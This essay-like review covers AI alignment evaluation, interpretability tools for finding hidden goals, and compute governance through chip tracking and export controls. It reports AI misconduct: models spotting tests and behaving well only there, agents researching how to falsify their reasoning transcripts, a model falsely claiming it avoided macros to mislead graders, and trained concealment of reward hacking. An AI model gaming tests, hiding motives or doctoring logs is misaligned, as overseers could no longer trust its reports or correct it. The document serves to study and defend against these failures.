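A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation measures what it does when it has a chance to misbehave. Alignment is hard to measure when the model knows it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often do recognise tests, as described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a November entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compare 19 alignment evaluations with 36 capability evaluations and find that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

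This makes a good result less reassuring. Suppose testers think a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model passes their test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

If a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well, it also passes 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 20%, and the testers have learned nothing. (These numbers are invented.) A model could also do badly on purpose in a capability evaluation, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, which still shows that the model has the ability.

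The evidence has changed quickly. In their review of studies of older models, Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". They also suspected that responsible researchers might never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions. For example, it would be irresponsible to let a model actually escape to find out whether it would.

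More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can do real harm. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test environment. Evaluation is therefore not automatically a no-regret measure, because testers have to contain the models they test.

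### Should crossing a threshold trigger an automatic response?

Test results can change what a company does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a release in a highly competitive market, which is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. The bad result was also more informative than a good one would have been, since a model that recognised the tests would have had reason to behave better in them.

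The case is weaker evidence about a fast takeover, because OpenAI withheld a product, whereas a dangerous model could do its damage inside the company without being released. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test just before release would come too late for those risks, so developers would need to test during training and before giving a model important internal work.

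OpenAI's managers also made the decision themselves. An automatic tripwire would take that choice away, for example by stopping training whenever a model passed a fixed score. Sarma and colleagues warn against such tripwires. They recommend that planners combine several imperfect signals and check them often, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. One sign they list, AI completing several-week software projects, may appear soon. On METR's scale, models at one week in November 2026 would reach two weeks around March 2027 if the trend held. But the measurements are so uncertain that a rule stopping all training at exactly two weeks could easily act months too early or too late. Developers would also have a strong reason to train models to score just below the limit.

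The reply is that people ignore thresholds that have no set response. Sarma and colleagues mention past milestones that did little to change policy, which supports this reply. Anthropic's threshold shows how this can happen even when a number is written down in advance. When the measurement came close, the company, its reviewers and outside commentators could all interpret it differently, and each month of argument would shorten the lead by a month.

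A temporary automatic pause would address much of both concerns. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the market falls by 7%, without first establishing why it fell, and people use the time to work out what is happening. An AI company could similarly stop using a new model for research for a few weeks once its score passed a threshold, while outside reviewers examined the evidence. A false alarm would delay the project by weeks instead of ending it, and managers who wanted to continue would have to make their case to someone else. The pause would still depend on rivals facing a similar rule, because a company that expected to lose its lead would be tempted to set the threshold too high.

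### What tests of a single model miss

Uuk and colleagues excluded from their review cases in which people voluntarily hand decisions over to AI, and capability tests don't measure these handovers either. The tests can show that AI has become able to do a job, which gives some notice because organisations usually take time to adopt it. But in the gradual account, the danger depends on how many organisations then hand the job over and whether they could take it back. A country can become far more dependent on AI without the models becoming more capable, so no level of ability can serve as the threshold for a warning. Testing institutions would be more useful. For example, a tax office could work without AI for a day and record what its staff could no longer do.

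Multipolar failures, such as Critch's flash war, can come from combinations of systems that each passed their tests. Testing combinations quickly becomes difficult because ten systems can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each system may run as thousands of copies. Some combinations are still worth testing, particularly those of systems that control weapons or trade in the same market, but testers can cover only a small part of what might happen.

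An open-weight model that passes every test can become dangerous later, because anyone who downloads it can train it further or give it better tools. No company can withdraw it once the danger is discovered. METR also says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases entirely. Tests of closed models can still help by showing what open-weight models are likely to do next. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind, a dangerous result at a leading company gives defenders about three months to prepare. That may be enough to repair important software, but it is very little time to stockpile a vaccine or pass a law.

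## Reading a model's internal workings

A misaligned model that recognises a test can pass it by behaving well. Interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might get around this problem. Its supporters see it as a hedge because developers could look inside a system for evidence of a hidden goal without relying on the system to behave honestly, whatever the goal is and however quickly the system becomes dangerous.

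The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why people want to read a model's internal workings. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The published reports mention no attempt to examine the main model's internal activity. METR couldn't query that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The written reasoning still had some value, since OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads such reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

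Reading a model's internals works as a hedge only if a hidden goal leaves traces that people can recognise, and if the developer looks for those traces and acts on what it finds.

### Probes, features, circuits and translations

When a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these numbers, but interpreting them is much harder.

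The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one thing. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, run the model on them, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe gives a request of n tokens the score

(1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is a list of weights that training adjusts. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

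Probes add little computation because they read activations the model computes anyway. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) roughly matched the accuracy of a separate language model that read the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. Earlier designs became unreliable on texts much longer than their training examples, and attackers who adapt their wording can still get past the new ones. Probes also need labelled examples, and developers have many for cyberattack requests but none for a goal they don't know the model has.

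Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They try to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and hope that each one corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as a question mark or the Russian language. If dᵢ is the pattern for feature i and fᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength, the rebuilt list is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

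‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once and make a good copy that nobody could interpret. A large λ makes it use few features but copy badly. The penalty also introduces biases, such as rewarding the autoencoder for understating the strength of every feature, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

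Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features combine to produce an answer. They estimate how much each feature affects later features and the output, then change a feature while the model runs to check the explanation. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together made the model draw less information from the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence for their explanation, though the task was very simple.

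The newest tools translate activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a model. They train one copy to describe a list of activations, h, in words, z, and the other to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

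‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt list. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. The finished tools captured 60–80% of the variation in activations.

The descriptions also have some connection to what a model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, they suggested that it had already chosen "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted the edited description back into activations, and added the resulting difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. People can catch those by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

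### Searching for a goal that researchers planted

Nobody knows which real models have hidden goals, so researchers test their tools on a model they have trained to have one. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 flaws in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal what it was doing.

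Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. This showed that an audit could succeed, but it was weaker evidence for interpretability because the training data contained the invented documents. Samuel Marks, who led the study, later listed ordinary searches of that data among the simple methods that had competed well with interpretability. If a goal emerged by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

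Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with AI auditors that could not see the training data. Auditors with the translation tool found the underlying motive in 12–15% of runs, against less than 3% for those with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Most audits with the tool still failed, even though the model certainly had such a motive. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

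The translation tool also complicates the claim that interpretability doesn't rely on the model's honesty, because the model that writes the descriptions starts out as a copy of the one under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the copy may report honestly even when the original would not, because training rewards complete descriptions. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a highly capable model that was trying to deceive its auditors.

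Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test, AuditBench, on 56 models they had built to cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool automatically generated many varied texts for the model to continue, and did not read any activations.

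Interpretability tools helped most with the easiest models. When researchers had implanted the behaviour through documents and used the milder training against confessing, the investigator's success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on average compared with conversation alone. This is a serious problem for the argument that interpretability is a hedge, because reading activations is supposed to be most valuable when a model conceals its aims well.

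The investigator was partly responsible for the failure. In one case, the features pointed to programming competitions, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed it. Better investigators might learn more from the same evidence. On the other hand, a behaviour that researchers add through brief training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually.

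### From full explanation to practical tools

Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would eventually list everything a model represents. In 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, phrases designed to get around a model's safety training.

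Classifiers based on a few features did worse on the new requests than an ordinary linear probe, which scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The team had expected the feature-based classifiers to do best, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The features were still useful for checking the training data. One for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so the team could correct the data.

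Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at finding flaws in data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

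Marks objected that DeepMind had chosen a poor test, because even a perfect list of features might not produce better classifiers. He also thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already. By December 2025 the DeepMind team was working on a similar principle. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

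The best results from 2026 are of this practical kind. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the translation tool to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The signs appeared in 16% of runs in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the percentages. The percentages are inexact because the tool reads only a sample of each response, but they can help a company decide which reassuring test results to distrust.

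The tool also gave evidence about a deception that nobody had planted. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason, but the translated activations described an attempt to mislead whoever graded the work. A careful reader of the program could have spotted the false line without the tool, but the tool added evidence of the motive.

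Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of priorities on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and monitors that read only written reasoning may therefore miss more. Staff also need to explain real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside organisations.

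Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that turn activations into text are more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The lack of a complete account weakens the hedge considerably, because a partial account can find some hidden goals but can't show that a model has none, as a complete one could in principle.

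### One powerful system with something to hide

Interpretability is best suited to a fast takeover by a misaligned system, because one system's goals decide the outcome. Its developer has full access to its activations and could discover the misalignment before the system has done anything wrong.

A clean audit would still be weak reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of hiding a dangerous goal, and an audit finds such goals 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance falls only to

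(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) ≈ 17.5%.

A positive result would be decisive in this example, but real tools raise false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 99% of sabotage and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and that one action in 100,000 is sabotage. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The committee in *AI 2027* faced a similar problem when it had alarming readings from error-prone probes and voted to keep using Agent-4. Investigators could check each alarm with slower methods if the company gave them time.

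A developer could also make its monitoring tools unreliable by training a model until they stop raising alarms. The training may remove the bad goal, or it may only teach the model to represent the goal in a form the tools miss. Keeping some tools out of training would help, since the developer could then use them as an independent check. Translating a model's internal information into words may also leave some of it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to verbalise, for example, the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input.

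Interpretability also works less well when AI development moves quickly. The main training stage for adapting the translation tool to a mid-sized open-weight model took a day and a half on 16 powerful chips, which is fast enough today. Tools also seem to carry over between closely related versions of a model. But researchers need longer to learn when to trust a tool's readings, and automated AI research could replace the model before they finish. Reading everything also takes a lot of compute, because the translation tool writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines. A company could run probes on all of a model's work and translate only the parts they flag as suspicious, but it would miss anything the probes failed to detect.

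### When every model does what its user asks

Under gradual loss of control, a model may have no hidden goal to find. A bank's model can assess loans exactly as the bank wishes while people lose influence because the bank no longer needs its staff. A perfect reading of the model's activations would show that it assesses loans, but not that the bank has stopped needing staff.

Interpretability has more to offer in Christiano's scenario, where AI systems learn to improve measurements instead of the things people care about. In Marks's example, training might produce a model that gives the answer it has worked out to be correct, or one that gives the answer people will believe is correct. If human judgement is the only check, the two can look identical from the outside. Tools that distinguished them could expose the second kind of model long before it became powerful enough to seize control.

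Good tools could also speed up the handover of work to AI. A ministry that trusted readings of a model's internal workings might dismiss the officials who used to check its decisions. This would make the ministry more dependent on the system even if the readings were accurate.

### Developers who do not look

In a multipolar world, a careful company can inspect its models thoroughly while a competitor skips inspection to save money. Publishing tools makes inspection cheaper, and Anthropic has released its translation code along with versions for several open-weight models. But access to these tools doesn't give a reckless developer a reason to use them, or to stop when it finds a problem.

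Critch stated a broader form of this doubt in 2020. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* compares research fields by how much they might reduce the risk of human extinction. In the discussion that followed, Critch attributed the largest share of the risk to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Giving everyone a more obedient AI system could increase the risk, because people would pursue conflicting aims more forcefully. On this view, interpretability that only helps owners control their own systems leaves most of the danger in place.

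Christiano replied that helping developers control what their systems try to do is a direct way to prevent AI from doing things nobody wants. Well-aligned systems could also represent people in markets and democracies, or help them negotiate agreements. But this reply depends on those institutions continuing to work, and in Critch's Production Web story, such institutions change too quickly for people to keep up.

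A better reply may come from Critch's own proposal to make AI systems transparent and visibly fair, so that people have less reason to fight over what the systems are doing. Interpretability could help if one company or government could use it to show a rival that a system had no hidden instructions. That would require tools good enough to rule out such instructions, and ways for the rival to check that it was examining the system actually in use.

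Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether research that makes AI more reliable makes the world safer. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so the released product would keep part of any improvement. The same dispute applies to interpretability. Critch's worry is reasonable if interpretability helps a company fix known faults, but it can delay a release if it reveals faults that the company's other tests would have missed.

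### Could interpretability speed up AI development?

Understanding a model can also help a company make it more capable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The translation tool's output suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Correcting such data improves the product whether or not it makes the model safer. Commercial interest is also growing. OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

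Interpretability could do net harm under a fast-takeover threat model, where time is scarce, if it substantially sped up capability research. The evidence so far is that it helps with debugging, a much smaller effect. The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders also weaken this objection, because if simpler methods can find the same flaws in training data, companies would probably have fixed many of them anyway. More powerful tools would increase both the safety benefit and the speedup. Developers can limit the speedup by putting more effort into monitors for deception than into tools for improving training data, though the translation tool already serves both purposes.

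## Controlling AI through computing power

Compute governance means using AI developers' dependence on specialised chips to influence who builds powerful AI and how. A company that skips its safety tests or hides the results still needs thousands of these chips to train a frontier model. The chips fill large buildings and use enormous amounts of electricity, so outsiders can often find them without the company's help.

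*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the founding account of how to control AI through computing power. Besides chips, AI needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those. Chips are easier to control because large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can withhold physical goods, and computing power is easy to measure. Only a few companies can design the best chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits. The 19 co-authors disagreed considerably about which policies were desirable, and they warned that badly designed ones could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

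### Counting chips and data centres

The simplest measure is to record where AI chips are. Manufacturers know how many they make and whom they sell to, and Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry. A government with such a registry could estimate what a company or country can train, and could ask about a large cluster with no declared purpose.

Outsiders can already do part of this. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and analysts' figures. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power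 since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Epoch AI made these estimates without any power to inspect, which is good evidence that large sites are hard to hide.

A concentrated supply chain makes it possible to track chips, but someone still has to track individual shipments, which are much easier to lose. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press investigations, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went. In an interview with congressional investigators, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made, according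 to the Republican account in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Even an accurate list of owners wouldn't reveal who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as belonging to SpaceXAI.

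### What a training threshold catches

The Californian and European laws use training compute to decide which developers have to report. Compute is useful here because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until later. The regulator learns that a large model exists and can demand tests or a safety plan.

A standard approximation gives the figure:

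training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model's parameters are mostly its weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian one of 10²⁶. But better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The table assumes that efficiency triples every year. Its last column uses a much stricter limit of 10²⁴. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training above that limit.

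| Years later | FLOP needed for the same ability | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4.4 × 10²³ | No | No |

The requirement falls below 10²⁴ after 5.2 years if efficiency doubles annually, 3.3 years if it triples, and 1.6 years if it rises tenfold.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed threshold will therefore continue to cover the leading developers, but it will miss those who, a few years later, reach abilities that once raised concern with less compute than the threshold.

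Newer ways of improving models weaken the threshold further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a developer gives the 400-billion-parameter model a million problems, with 16 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those 80 billion tokens and training on them takes about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. This could greatly improve the model's mathematics or programming while adding little to the total counted against the threshold.

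A model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers. Writing 500 tokens takes this model about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and writing 50,000 takes a hundred times as much, but neither adds to its training compute. Two users can therefore get very different abilities from the same model, depending on how much compute they use to run it. This makes a training-compute threshold a poor measure of danger, though it still works as an easy first filter for deciding which models to test.

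### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Licensing is the most direct use of its position in the supply chain, because it lets the government see who is buying and refuse sales. The policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips.

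Critics thought the rule gave away an advantage. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, told TIME that limited access to chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI and that the rule would significantly increase China's capabilities. Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked the H200s at first, so the rule's effect also depended on Beijing's decisions.

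Smugglers have also supplied a large share of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports described as diverted or missing, then adjusted for undetected cases and doubtful allegations. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell. Together they gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

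Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some mismatch is normal, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so the countries' records differ for a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the worldwide ratio of chips to power, that would be around 2 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may include another year of smuggling. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the estimate, and readers can't check most of it.

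Running at 40% of their top speed, 660,000 H100s in one place could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but even a tenth of them could do it in a little over seven months. Leaky export controls therefore do more to limit how many large projects China can run at once than to prevent it from running one.

### Who is renting the computer?

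A company that can't import chips may rent them in another country. Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to do this. The cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and can cut off their access. It may not know what they are computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, like the identity checks banks carry out, to learn how Chinese companies use American computing power and get around existing rules.

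An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there.

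"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 39 days for one of 10²⁴. If efficiency tripled each year, then four years from now a customer just below the threshold could train the equivalent of today's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in 17 days. The threshold is strict enough for now, but efficiency gains will weaken it as much as they weaken the training thresholds.

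The rule counts chips in "linked" data centres together, which makes it harder to split an order between sites, but it can't do much about customers who conceal their owners. Another gap, according to Nanos and colleagues, is that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Their article also cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. If the reports are right, the rule has already affected far more than its intended targets.

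### Checks built into the chip

Paper records depend on honest customers, so some legislators want evidence from the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters of advanced chips to provide some means of detecting illegal diversion, either built into the chips or used alongside them. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

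A location signal could work by timing. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so the government would have to decide how to treat chips that don't reply. A chip in Malaysia doing work for a Chinese customer would still pass, because the signal doesn't show who is using the chip.

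The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but the basic technique is simple enough to make the claim believable.

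The bill may still achieve little. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to move the evidence. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose a weak option. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but both objections follow from the quoted text. In late 2026 Congress was considering including the bill in its annual defence legislation.

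More ambitious designs would check or restrict what chips do. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that report the kind of work they are doing without revealing its content, chips that communicate too slowly for thousands of them to train one model, and large training runs that start only after several parties approve. They thought some of these ideas needed fundamental research first, but new hardware could spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so a requirement on every new chip would cover most of the world's capacity within a year or so.

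### How much compute would a takeover need?

Export controls do little against a fast takeover that begins in a leading American company, because the company already has its chips. Domestic limits could help, but only if the dangerous system needs a large data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some models that anyone can already download took more than that to train, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

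Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, makes the most direct case that compute limits would fail. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new approach, not today's language models, and to need very little computing power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so in principle general intelligence doesn't require a data centre. If a small group discovered how to reproduce it, regulators watching large clusters would see nothing unusual.

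The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but not that anyone is close to achieving it. Developers have strong reasons to look for cheaper methods, yet they are still multiplying their training compute every year, which makes Byrnes's scenario less likely in the near future without ruling it out. A compute limit might even make the scenario more likely by giving talented researchers a reason to work on methods that need few chips.

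A more immediate problem is that AI could accelerate the search for efficiency gains in today's systems. With efficiency tripling each year, the computing power needed for a given ability takes 3.3 years to fall from 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to below 10²⁴. If automated researchers made that progress ten times as fast, it would take about four months. At the fiftyfold speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, it would take just over three weeks, which is too little time for any legislature to revise a threshold.

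But automated researchers would still need compute for experiments. A limit on a company's total computing power would slow software research as well as large training runs, while a limit on the size of one run would not restrict the experiments. How much the total limit helps depends on whether clever researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Scher and colleagues don't rely on it and would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, enforcing the ban with interviews and whistleblowers. Such a ban is much more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to check, because a new idea doesn't show up in electricity records.

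Limits on training also don't restrict how many copies of the finished model a company can run. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in 90 days takes about 12,000 H100s at 40% of top speed. Running it takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so even at 4% of top speed, the same chips could run more than 10,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. A government worried about automated research would need to know how companies divide their chips between serving customers and their own AI research.

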